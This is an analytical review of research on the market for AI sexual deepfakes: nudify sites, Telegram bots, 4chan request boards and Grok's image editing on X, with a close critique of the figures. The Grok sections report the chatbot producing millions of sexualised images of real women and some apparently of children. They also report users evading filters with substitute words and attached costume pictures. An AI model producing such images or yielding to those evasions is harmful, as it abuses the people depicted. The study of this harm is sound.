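In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 nudify websites in July 2024. They found the sites through lists kept by campaign groups and articles ranking the "top" apps, and stopped when further searching turned up nothing new. They went through each site as a new customer would, recording its pictures, wording, features and prices. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their findings describe what the sites advertised, not how well the products worked.

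Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Seventeen had pictures of women in varying states of undress on the landing page, and 14 mentioned only women or girls in their text. Nine offered to put the person in the photograph into a sexual scene. Half of the sites required this person's consent in their terms of service, but none checked for it.

These are counts of sellers, so they show whom sellers expected customers to want pictures of, which may differ from whose pictures customers uploaded. The technology news site DIGIT, reporting on UK teenagers, cites an estimate that 99% of nude deepfakes show girls and women, and attributes this to tools that often fail on pictures of boys and men. But DeepNude had the same problem in 2019, and if many customers wanted pictures of men, it should have been profitable for sellers to fix it in the years since.

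At least one operator seems to be looking for other customers. It runs three promotional accounts on X, each aimed at an audience of a different gender or sexual orientation, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism and online abuse.

Most sites let people start for free. Eight of the 20 would undress the person in a photograph for free, but blurred the result or covered it with a large watermark until the customer paid. At the cheapest paid tier, an image cost $0.31 on average, with prices ranging from $0.06 to $1 across sites. Customers bought credits or a monthly subscription, and the more expensive plans often added speed, better quality or watermark removal. Four sites had a single plan, which averaged $16 a month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue lists similar prices for early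 2026, typically $0.10 to $0.50 an image.

One of the 20 sites employed people to make the images with AI tools and charged $20 per image, about 65 times the average on the automated sites. This comparison is probably the fairest measure of how much automation has cut the price. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) compares nudify prices with the average of $87.50 charged by providers on MrDeepFakes, but that price was for a video, which takes more work than a still image. However, Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that more and more nudify services can turn one photograph into a short explicit video.

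Five of the 20 sites also rented out their model, for $20 to $299 a month, to people who wanted to sell the same service under their own name. A count of sites therefore overstates the number of independent suppliers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue compared the sites' icons, contact details and hosting, and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator.

### How customers arrive

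The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites in March 2026 that together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month over the preceding winter. It compares this with 24 million visitors to 34 services in one month of 2023, and concludes that the market has grown. But much of the increase may come from counting more sites, because the average per site fell from about 700,000 visitors to about 220,000. The 181 sites also include face-swap and image-editing tools that some people use for harmless purposes, and anyone who visited three sites was probably counted three times.

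Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tracks a narrower list of sites. Its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten leading nudify sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. The ten busiest sites in the Institute's sample had about 54 million visits a month, which suggests how much the broader definition adds. Traffic to the core nudify sites looks steady, although visits to one of Indicator's ten more than doubled.

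Just over half of the visits to the Institute's ten busiest sites came directly, from people who typed the address, used a bookmark or followed a link that the tracking firm could not identify. Another quarter came from search engines, 16% from links on other websites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertising. Most visitors were therefore already looking for such a site or knew where to find one, though some may have first heard of it through an advertisement, which these figures would not show.

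Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram in 2025. But the most popular services rely more on referrals from adult websites and content creators than on advertising, and seem to have steady repeat customers, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*.

Eight of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied paid selected promoters, known as affiliates, a share of the revenue from each customer they brought in. The sites that disclosed this share paid between 25% and 50%. Five sites also gave ordinary users two or three free images for each new user they recruited.

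These rewards make it hard to judge demand from how often people recommend an app. On six Reddit boards about sexual AI images, one app had the most mentions until October 2025, when its operator changed the terms so that it could end rewards and remove users' credits. Butler found that mentions then dwindled and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. This suggests that many of the earlier recommendations depended on the reward, though this is a single app and something else that month may have caused the drop.

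### Estimates of revenue

For Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 sites by hand and combined the results with data from third-party platforms. Indicator believes this produced the first estimate of the sites' total turnover, which Ding and colleagues cite as $36 million. The estimate covers yearly sales and was made without the operators' accounts, so it could be well off in either direction.

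As a rough check, $36 million a year at $16 a month would require about 190,000 subscribers. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The required subscribers would equal less than 1% of those visits, so the estimate does not require an implausible number of people to pay.

One site says it has paid its affiliates more than $2.6 million, at up to 40% of the revenue they bring in. If that is true, affiliates alone have brought it at least $6.5 million in sales, over an unknown period. The site has a reason to exaggerate, since it uses the figure to recruit more affiliates. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, describes what appears to be the same claim in *Don't Look at This Photograph* but could not verify it.

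Even if the true total were a tenth of $36 million, it would be about fifty times the value of public paid requests on MrDeepFakes, which came to roughly $73,000 over nearly six years. Private sales on that site are unlikely to close the gap. Nudify apps offer a much larger choice of targets, but they are also cheaper, faster and easier to use, so the choice of targets cannot explain the whole difference.

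### Dependence on ordinary firms

Nearly all of this trade happens in the open. Lakatos found signs that 62 of the 85 sites used services from Amazon or Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites. On 53 of them, customers could sign in with a Google account. In the Institute's larger sample, 104 of 181 sites used Cloudflare.

Operators have worked hardest to avoid scrutiny of how they take payment. Of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, including five that accepted nothing else, while eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. Some offered discounts of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency. By 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue was finding card checkouts that settled in cryptocurrency behind the scenes, which makes it harder for card companies to recognise what they are processing. It found no evidence that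 the mainstream payment companies knew what customers were buying.

Because so many sites use the same few suppliers, a decision by one supplier could disrupt a large part of the market. The disruption might not last, since the sites use standard software that operators can quickly move to another host. Pressure has had some effect on the app stores. Nudify apps were easy to find on both Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up.

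### From celebrities to people the user knows

Sellers expect customers to have someone they know in mind. Two of the 20 sites referred to the customer's own "girl", "woman" or "girlfriend", and another encouraged people who did not dare talk to the person they loved to upload her photograph instead. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found promotional text about undressing ex-girlfriends.

Advertising is only indirect evidence of whose photographs customers upload, but nobody outside these businesses has counted. The number of victims gives a better idea of the change. MrDeepFakes depicted roughly 3,800 named people, while UN News' *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in a single year. The figure is from a study by the UN children's agency UNICEF, the police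 organisation Interpol and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. It covers every kind of tool, not only nudify apps, but celebrities can be only a tiny fraction of so many children.

Nudify apps have made ordinary people targets of sexual deepfakes, but celebrities are still targeted too. In January 2024, one post with sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had more than 45 million views on X within 17 hours. One of the nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues visited used explicit fakes of Hollywood actors to advertise itself.

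Users are more likely to want to humiliate the target when they know her. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 109,972 posts related to sexual deepfakes from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and early March 2026. The target was "my girlfriend" in 45 posts and "my ex" in 30. One person wanted to leak a fake nude into the group chat of a woman he accused of ruining a friend's life, at a time when he thought she was especially unstable.

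The Institute concludes that control and power drive this activity more fundamentally than sexual gratification. The forum posts it studied are weak evidence for that ranking, because people who make pictures only for themselves have little reason to post about it. The apps receive tens of millions of visits a month, and many of those could be for private use that a study of forum posts would miss.

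### What pupils report

Pupils can readily use nudify apps on one another because they know one another, have photographs of one another, and can usually get past a site's age check. Of the 163 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from the UK, only two verified that the user was an adult. Another 61 required only a click on a button, and the remaining 100 had neither a check nor a warning.

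In the United States, 6% of teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them and 10% said they knew a victim, according to *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse. The survey covered 1,200 young people, some of them over 18, so the 6% represents at most about 70 victims. Thorn's press release, *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), gives a higher figure for knowing a victim, apparently because it includes the young adults.

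Other surveys found very different rates. In some of the countries in UNICEF's study, 1 in 25 children had been a target in the past year. In Spain, one in five young people told the charity Save the Children that they had been a target while still a minor, as Lakatos reports. Part of this gap arises because the questions cover different lengths of time. If a child faced a 4% risk every year, independent of earlier years, the chance of becoming a target at least once in five years would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. But 4% is the top of UNICEF's range, and children who have been targeted once may be more likely to be targeted again, so the different time periods cannot fully explain the gap. Nor do they explain why the Spanish rate is more than three times the American one.

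The number of victims is even harder to estimate from survey questions about other people, because hundreds of students can hear about the same picture. Common Sense Media (2026), for example, cites a survey in which 12% of US high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes of someone connected with their school.

In the UK figures that DIGIT gives, boys were twice as likely as girls to report "an experience" with a nude deepfake, 18% against 9%. This does not mean that boys are the main victims, because an experience can include making a deepfake, and boys were more likely to be the creators and girls the victims.

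Less is known about the pupils who make these images, because few admit to it. In a 2024 Thorn survey cited by Common Sense Media, one in ten children aged 9 to 17 said they knew someone who had used AI to make nude images of other children. In Thorn's later survey, 71% of the small number of young people who said they had made such images had found the tools through social media, and 53% through a search engine (Education Week, 2025). Social media may matter more than its 3.6% share of visits suggests, because a pupil has to discover a site only once.

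### Incidents that became public

Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* describes a map, made with the magazine Wired, of 88 known incidents at schools in 28 countries. The 640 victims average about seven per incident, but many news articles didn't give the number of victims, so the true average is higher. The map covers the undressing of girls and young women, so it cannot show what proportion of all victims are girls.

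The gap between the 640 known school cases and UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million shows how few cases reach the press. UNICEF's figure is uncertain, since UN News presents it as a minimum and Indicator as a maximum. But even if the true total were a tenth of that figure, the known school cases would make up only about 0.5% of it.

In the reported cases, the offenders are typically boys at the victims' own school. Education Week mentions boys as young as 14 who made fake nudes of female classmates and shared them on sites such as Snapchat. At a middle school in Louisiana, fake nudes of several girls spread among the students in the autumn of 2025. The authorities charged two boys, but by then the school had expelled one of the victims for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the pictures, according to the Associated Press' *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem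 for Schools* (2025).

Sharing pictures around a school suggests a wish to humiliate the target, impress friends, or both. But schools and journalists learn of cases mainly because someone shared the pictures, so reported cases cannot show how common these motives are.

Staff can be targets too. Australia's online safety regulator has reported more than 100 cases of malicious AI content aimed at school communities, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target School Communities in Australia* (2026). The offenders used photographs from schools' own social media accounts, and the regulator urged schools to reconsider posting pictures of pupils. The cases include non-sexual content such as memes as well as sexual abuse material, so they should not be added to Indicator's 88.

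### Telegram bots in South Korea

The largest known school scandal came to light in South Korea in May 2024. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang et al., 2026) reconstructs it from news reports, legal documents and earlier research. People from the same school or community gathered in Telegram chat rooms, where they shared photographs of women and girls they knew and made sexual deepfakes of them. The victims came from more than 500 schools and included teachers and middle and high school pupils.

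One chat room had more than 220,000 participants and a bot that produced a sexual deepfake within five to seven seconds of receiving a woman's photograph. There may be fewer offenders than participants, because some members may have joined without using the bot and one person can have several accounts. Even so, a very large number of people found the room and chose to join it.

The bots charged in much the same way as the websites. New users got a few free images and then paid in a virtual currency called diamonds, which they bought with cryptocurrency or earned by inviting other people. Reported prices were as low as about 2,000 won for an image and 13,000 won, or roughly $10, for a video. Users who paid more got more explicit or detailed results.

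Cha and colleagues also describe a 2021 case in which a customer quickly became a supplier. A middle school student paid someone online for a sexual deepfake of two 15-year-old girls. The student then learned to make such deepfakes, produced 177, including some of children, and sold them in Telegram chat rooms.

An earlier Korean case, the "Nth room", which became public in 2019, also took place on Telegram, but its offenders blackmailed women and girls into producing sexual material of themselves. They picked out vulnerable minors who already posted intimate pictures on anonymous accounts, whom they could control by threatening to reveal their identities. Makers of deepfakes need only a profile picture and no contact with the target, so they can also target classmates and teachers whom a blackmailer would have had no hold over.

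South Korea has since aimed part of its law at demand, by making it illegal to own, buy or view sexual deepfakes.

### Sexual AI services on Fiverr

Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman found 593 listings for sexually explicit AI services on Fiverr, a mainstream marketplace for freelance services such as design and translation. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some offered to train a custom LoRA for making explicit pictures, a service that earlier studies had not recorded on such marketplaces.

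The 593 should not all be counted in the market for sexual deepfakes. More than half of the sellers (54.2%) aimed their work at OnlyFans, where subscribers pay for mostly sexual content, and 24.1% at Fanvue, a similar site. A buyer who wants to earn money from subscribers needs many consistent pictures of one woman, who does not have to be a real person. Other buyers may be performers ordering pictures of themselves.

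Of the listings, 82.8%, or about 491, had features that could be used for deepfakes. Dawoud and colleagues do not separate listings that depict real people from those that sell invented personas, and the features cannot be used to separate them, because a tool that keeps an invented woman's face the same across pictures can also copy a real woman's face. If the percentages for features and for OnlyFans refer to the same set of listings, at least 37% of listings must have fallen into both groups. The 491 listings are therefore those where a buyer might have been able to order a sexual deepfake of a real person, and the number of buyers who did so could be far smaller.

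## 4chan: free requests for images of private people

Users of 4chan's Adult Requests board can post a photograph of someone and ask for a sexual deepfake of that person without paying, registering or giving a name. Before generative AI, they asked for sexual images edited in Photoshop. The board does not limit requests to celebrities, so it is better evidence than MrDeepFakes of whom people choose when they can ask for anyone.

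A requester usually posts an ordinary photograph of a clothed person with a few words of instruction. Providers, known on the board as "wizards", pick the requests they like and post the results in the same thread.

Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads, containing 80,366 posts, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They used software to sort the 49,874 images and videos in these threads and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, about a third of them videos. They then used Google's Gemini model to check whether each one depicted a celebrity. By this measure, 55.8% of the files and 74.75% of the 16,876 requests targeted private people.

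### From requests to finished images

| | Private people | Celebrities | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 12,615 | 4,261 | 74.8% |
| Answered requests | 2,740 | 1,074 | 71.8% |
| Files | about 13,400 | about 10,700 | 55.8% |

A request counts as answered if a sexual deepfake of the same person appears anywhere in the thread. Providers answered 21.7% of requests for private people and 25.2% of requests for celebrities. This difference explains only three percentage points of the 19-point gap between private people's share of requests and their share of files.

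The other 16 points arise because there were about ten celebrity files per answered celebrity request, but only about five private files per answered private request. Providers may have made more pictures per request when the target was famous. They also post pictures that nobody requested, and these probably depict celebrities more often than the requests do. If each answered request led to one file, 53% of the remaining 20,000 files would depict private people, and if each led to three, 41% would.

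Providers also have better tools for depicting celebrities. Users of the board shared 864 explicit LoRAs of particular people, and 98.6% of these LoRAs were of female celebrities. Many were still available after their original host had deleted them. SDXL, an open-weight image model that works with many of these LoRAs, produced 36.4% of the fully AI-generated images of celebrities but 18.2% of such images of private people. Video models need no LoRA because they can animate a single photograph, and private people made up a larger share of videos (60.3%) than of images (53.5%).

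Requests probably overstate how much of the total demand is for private people, because someone who wants a fake of a famous actress can often find one or download a LoRA of her, while someone who wants a fake of a colleague has to ask for it or make it himself. The 74.75% is therefore a share of the demand that existing material has not met.

Much of that demand stayed unmet, since about 13,000 requests got no visible answer. Some requesters may have received a picture privately, and the face-matching software must have missed some answers because the face was unclear. The software may also have counted unrelated pictures as answers. If someone had posted a fake of an actress for other reasons, a request for her in the same thread would count as answered. Such coincidences must be rarer for private people, so providers may not favor celebrity requests at all.

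### Why private targets escaped notice

Cui and colleagues give three reasons why earlier research missed private targets. One is that the material depicting them is spread over many people. The 50 most targeted celebrities accounted for 38% of all celebrity files, or about 80 files each, so anyone browsing the board keeps seeing the same faces. A private person may appear in only a few files, so no single case stands out.

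Private people account for 55.8% of the files but probably a larger share of the victims. Cui and colleagues do not report how many private people they found, but the celebrity files depict 2,700 people, an average of about four files each, and private people probably averaged fewer.

Another reason is that fakes of private people circulate less. Strangers have little reason to repost a picture of someone they have never heard of, and 4chan deletes threads within days. Conversations also move to private apps. *High risk, small platforms* (Oehmig, 2026) found 318 mentions of the messaging app Kik and 271 of Discord in 7,616 4chan posts about sexual deepfakes.

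The last reason is that private people's cases get less press coverage.

But some researchers had noticed much earlier that private people were being targeted. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, investigated a Telegram bot that made fake nude images of women from a single photograph. In a poll of the bot's users that opened in July 2019, 70% said they used it on private people and 16% on celebrities. Users chose whether to answer, so the percentages are rough, but most of the pictures in the bot's sharing channels also showed private people.

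### How secure the majority is

Gemini, which classified the people in the images as celebrities or private people, was correct on 88 of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, but Gemini was given only the picture, not the follower count. Its instructions also described professional lighting and a clean background as signs of a celebrity. It could easily misclassify a minor influencer who photographs herself in a messy bedroom as a private person, so the errors probably inflate the share of private people.

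In the worst case, all of the errors would be public figures whom the program classified as private people. With an error rate of 12%, the private share would then fall to about 44% of files and 63% of requests. Because the test covered only 100 images, the true error rate could be 20%, but even then private people would make up about 55% of requests. The finding that private people are the majority is therefore fairly secure for requests but not for files.

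Another weakness of the figure for files is that the software checked whether a sexual image was AI-generated, but not whether the person in it exists. An invented woman would count as a private person. This is less of a problem for requests, which usually come with a photograph of the target.

The count of requests is uncertain. The program that identified them classified 95% of 200 posts correctly. At the same error rate, it would have misclassified about 4,000 of the 80,366 posts, a number equal to almost a quarter of the requests. If most of those errors were posts wrongly counted as requests, the true total could be closer to 13,000.

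A smaller, hand-labelled sample supports the main finding. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a rise in posts on the board after April 2025. They read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and found that 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes. Requesters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, and most targets seemed to be private people, though the paper gives no percentage for this.

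The 86.1% covers only the posts that start threads, so it is compatible with the finding that requests made up only 21% of all posts. The threads that Cui and colleagues collected averaged 22 posts each. If 86.1% of their opening posts were requests, requests would make up about 18% of replies, and the rest would be finished pictures, thanks and conversation.

### A change over time or a different board

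Cui and colleagues describe a shift from celebrities to private people, but their comparison of 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier studies exaggerates it. MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities, although Han and colleagues found that it did little to enforce this rule. The Telegram poll suggests that many people wanted pictures of private people as soon as a tool could make them from one photograph.

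Different groups on 4chan also choose different targets. Butler and colleagues studied a long-running thread on another board between June and November 2025, and counted 6,098 posts requesting celebrities but only 190 requesting people the user knew in real life. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers' software read only text and could not classify a request that consisted of a photograph and the word "please". At least 64% of the thread's 17,702 image requests got no label for the type of target.

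But people who make and trade LoRAs also used the thread, and its guides linked to ready-made LoRAs of celebrities. One user asked how to make realistic pictures of people he knew. Another, who said he had made LoRAs of every girl he knew, told him to follow the same guide with photographs of the girl he wanted. The thread's users could therefore have targeted private people, but targeting celebrities took less work.

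The thread moved to the Adult Requests board on 21 November 2025, about two months before Cui and colleagues began collecting data. If the thread's members were still active, they may have posted many of the celebrity files that nobody had requested.

The timing of the study may also have raised the celebrity share. The Winter Olympics took place during the 41 days, and Graphika's *Abusing Athletes* reports that 4chan users have made and traded sexual deepfakes of female Olympic athletes. On X, however, private people made up only 22.7% of the targets of Grok's sexual images, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*.

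### Providers who set conditions

Providers receive more than four requests for every one they answer, so they can choose their victims. Cui and colleagues identified 61 providers who posted under a name and contributed at least five sexual deepfakes. Together they made 4,981 files, or 20.7% of the total. The ten busiest made about two-thirds of these files, and one provider made 780, an average of 19 a day. Since 91% of posts on the board are anonymous, some anonymous providers may be just as productive.

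Six of the ten busiest providers opened threads inviting requests on their own terms. One accepted only photographs of Asian people whom the requester knew in real life, and ruled out celebrities and people known from Instagram. Another preferred pretty young women, and told requesters they would have a better chance if they gave the target's name and explained how they knew her. Other rules were practical, such as one provider's menu of three sexual scenes and limit of one photograph at a time.

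Providers who ask for a name and a relationship seem to find the picture more interesting because the requester knows the woman. Their questions also make the abuse more dangerous for her, since anyone who reads the thread can connect the picture with her.

These rules also affect the figures on demand. If a popular provider refuses celebrities, his thread will attract mostly requests for private people. Cui and colleagues do not report how many of the 12,615 private requests came from such threads, so it is unclear how far the 74.75% reflects providers' preferences. The five threads with the most requests all belonged to named providers, and total requests peaked when the busiest provider opened new threads. Cui and colleagues conclude that active providers increase demand. Some requesters may have been waiting for a provider to appear, but others probably had the idea only when they saw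 the offer.

Providers gain little from the board itself except recognition. Oehmig describes requesters who addressed providers as "Boss" or "Master" and openly offered praise in return for pictures. She counted 777 uses of "wizard" or "wiz", though some of these may only have been calls for any available provider. Some providers put a Discord or Telegram contact in their username and sell custom work there, so the free pictures serve as advertising, much as free videos did on MrDeepFakes.

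The supply does not depend entirely on the 61 named providers, and 17 of them teach others how to make the pictures. In the thread that Butler and colleagues studied, 71 named users began posting their own sexual deepfakes after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously exchanged posts with someone who gave technical help. The help may not have caused them to start, because people who already planned to make pictures had more reason to seek advice. But only 62 of the thread's 17,702 image requests got a direct reply with a picture, so anyone who wanted one had good reason to learn.

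Requesters' motives are harder to establish. Many posts in Oehmig's collection asked for humiliating scenes, and one requester described a picture of a woman as revenge on her husband. A few users welcomed the distress they expected to cause. Oehmig found the posts by searching for keywords and does not estimate how common such motives are.

Cui and colleagues do not report the sex of the private targets, so their data do not give a ratio of women to men. The 98.6% figure for women covers only explicit LoRAs of celebrities. The girlfriends and wives in the sampled opening posts suggest that most private targets are also women, but a coworker or classmate could be of either sex, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not count them.

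## Grok on X: sexual image editing inside a social network

Elon Musk's company xAI, now owned by SpaceX and called SpaceX Super Intelligence, makes the chatbot Grok. The company built Grok into Musk's social network X in December 2024. Users can now tag Grok's account under a post, and it replies publicly in the same thread.

Grok saves someone who wants a sexual deepfake most of the work. A customer of a nudify app has to find the app, upload a photograph, and post the result elsewhere if he wants other people to see it. On X, the photograph is often already in the thread, and Grok posts the edited picture publicly in its reply. The user also doesn't have to persuade another person to make the picture, as he would a "wizard" on 4chan.

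### From release to restrictions

Grok's image tools reached all X users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). By late December, users were flooding Grok's account with requests to edit real photographs of women and children to undress them, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses (*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times, 2026).

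A PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts from this period, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on how to word prompts, and some replied to women's selfies by asking Grok to undress them.

X first responded by warning users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that at the start of January X's Safety account said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) quotes a post about "lapses in safeguards", but the chatbot's account posted it, so it is poor evidence of what the company knew.

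On 9 January X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing real people into revealing clothing. But the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Malaysia and Indonesia had meanwhile announced temporary bans on Grok.

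### Three million images in eleven days

The best-known estimate of the surge comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made on X from 29 December to 8 January, and used AI to help classify the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Applied to all 4.6 million, that share is about 3 million images in 11 days, or 190 a minute.

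The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to depict children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because this estimate rests on so few cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Sampling error has little effect on the estimate of 3 million sexualised images, but that estimate depends heavily on how "sexualised" is defined. The CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without consent, according to an AFP report on LexisNexis. Its total may include images that people requested of themselves, so it is not a count of sexual deepfakes.

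The New York Times separately estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. It then checked a selection by hand.

Part of the gap between 65% and 41% exists because the CCDH counted men and children as well as women. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images from 25 December to 1 January, and that 81% of those people presented as women. If women made up the same share of people in the CCDH's sexualised images, about 53% of its sample would be sexualised images of women, still well above 41%. The New York Times was probably also stricter about what counts as sexual.

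Even the lower estimate amounts to 200,000 images a day. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, users posted about 590 sexual deepfakes a day. If only one in ten of Grok's images depicted a real woman without her consent, Grok would still have made more than 30 times as many deepfakes a day as the board's users posted.

### What Grok still produced after the restrictions

For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected about 2 million conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They used ten accounts to visit the page listing Grok's replies at random times and save the latest conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

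The open-weight model Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations as ones in which the user seemed to have asked for a sexual deepfake and received one. One person reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

The true rate could be somewhat higher. Users or X had probably deleted many of the images that the researchers could not retrieve, and deleted images may be more likely to be abusive. If all 1,436 missing conversations had involved sexual deepfakes, the rate would be 5.8%. The researchers also checked only 100 of the conversations that the model had not flagged. If the model had missed sexual deepfakes in 1% of all unflagged conversations, the overall rate would be about 4%.

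The 3.05% rate was measured after X had introduced both restrictions, and nobody has an earlier figure from the same method. The table shows why the January estimates cannot be used instead.

| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of images |
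| The New York Times | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% of image conversations |

Sexual deepfakes probably became less common on X after January, though it is unclear by how much. The figures of 65% and 3.05% use different definitions, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The 3.05% figure also can't show how well X's filters worked, because the sample leaves out conversations in which Grok refused to make an image.

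In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for research access to its data under a provision of EU law, and X declined. Marsh, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked the group's research into sexual deepfakes.

Most of the successful requests were for edits to an existing photograph. In 60.4% of the confirmed cases the user asked for more revealing clothing, in 54.1% for a sexualised outfit, and in 42.2% for the removal of clothing or more nudity. Many asked for several of these at once. Only 5.2% specifically asked for swimwear, although bikinis had been a large part of the January trend. X's filters may have blocked the word "bikini" but missed "bunny suit". Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, summarised by Fontana and colleagues, found that users used substitute terms to evade the safeguards.

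Some requests contained no suspicious words. In 28.4% of cases the user asked for a particular costume, typically by attaching a picture of it and asking Grok to put it on the target. A filter has to examine both pictures as well as the text to recognise such a request.

### Who the targets were

Most of the conversations (85.9%) had a single target. Across all conversations, 80.9% of targets appeared feminine and 19.1% masculine. The model's labels for apparent gender were correct 99.5% of the time in a check of 200 targets. AI Forensics had found almost the same share of women before the restrictions, though its figure was for all people shown in minimal attire.

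Men made up a larger share of targets than on MrDeepFakes, where they were less than 5%. One reason may be that public threads are a good place for mockery. Donald Trump appeared in 20 conversations, including one that showed him in a gothic bunny costume, and Musk was also among the most frequent targets. But mockery of politicians can't explain most of the difference, because politicians were only 5.3% of targets. Even if all of them were men, excluding them would raise the share of women only to about 85%.

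The model also sorted the 1,822 targets by public role.

| Role | Targets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content creators | 458 | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 436 | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 414 | 22.7% |
| Other | 304 | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 113 | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 97 | 5.3% |

These figures are much less reliable than those for gender, because the model chose the right role for only 52% of the 200 targets. The two human annotators also found the task hard and often disagreed before they settled on an answer. It is difficult to tell from a photograph and a short profile whether a woman is a private person or earns money from her followers.

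The shares could still be roughly right if the errors cancelled out, but they may not have. The model's errors were mostly confusions between private individuals, content creators and "other", so the combined share of these three groups, 64.5% of targets, is more reliable than the share of any one of them. Private individuals could easily be a third or even half of all targets. They could also be fewer than 22.7%, although Fontana and colleagues consider that figure conservative.

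The figures for celebrities and politicians are probably more accurate, since the model named well-known people correctly about 85% of the time. X users seem to have targeted famous people often, but the 22.7% figure is too uncertain to show how much less often they targeted private people than 4chan's requesters did.

### The accounts behind the requests

Of the 19,998 users in the sample who got Grok to make an image, 839 (4.2%) were responsible for the 1,526 confirmed cases. Most of them (669) had only one case. The 170 repeat users, about a fifth of the 839, accounted for 857 cases (56.2%), and the nine most active accounted for 309 (20.3%). The busiest fifth of requesters on X made about the same share of requests as the busiest fifth of those who posted bounties for real people on Civitai.

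The nine users averaged 34 cases each over 37 days, in a sample that contains only some of their requests. Their preferences could noticeably affect the figures on targets. For example, if two or three of them preferred to target men, they could account for much of the masculine share.

X could therefore prevent a good deal of abuse by watching accounts as well as images. Suspending every account after its first confirmed case would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%), assuming nobody came back under a new name. The benefit would probably be greater, because many of the 669 users with one case may have made other requests outside the sample. X would also need to block the images themselves, because suspensions would not have prevented the 839 first cases.

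An account's history can also help interpret an ambiguous request. Asking Grok to open two buttons on a shirt may be harmless, but the request is easy to recognize as abuse when the user has made similar ones with photographs of 30 different women. This pattern appears only once people are using the service, so testing the model before release cannot reveal it.

X is better placed to act on this information than 4chan, where most posts are anonymous. To return, a suspended subscriber has to open another account and pay again.

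### Did Grok create the demand or reveal it?

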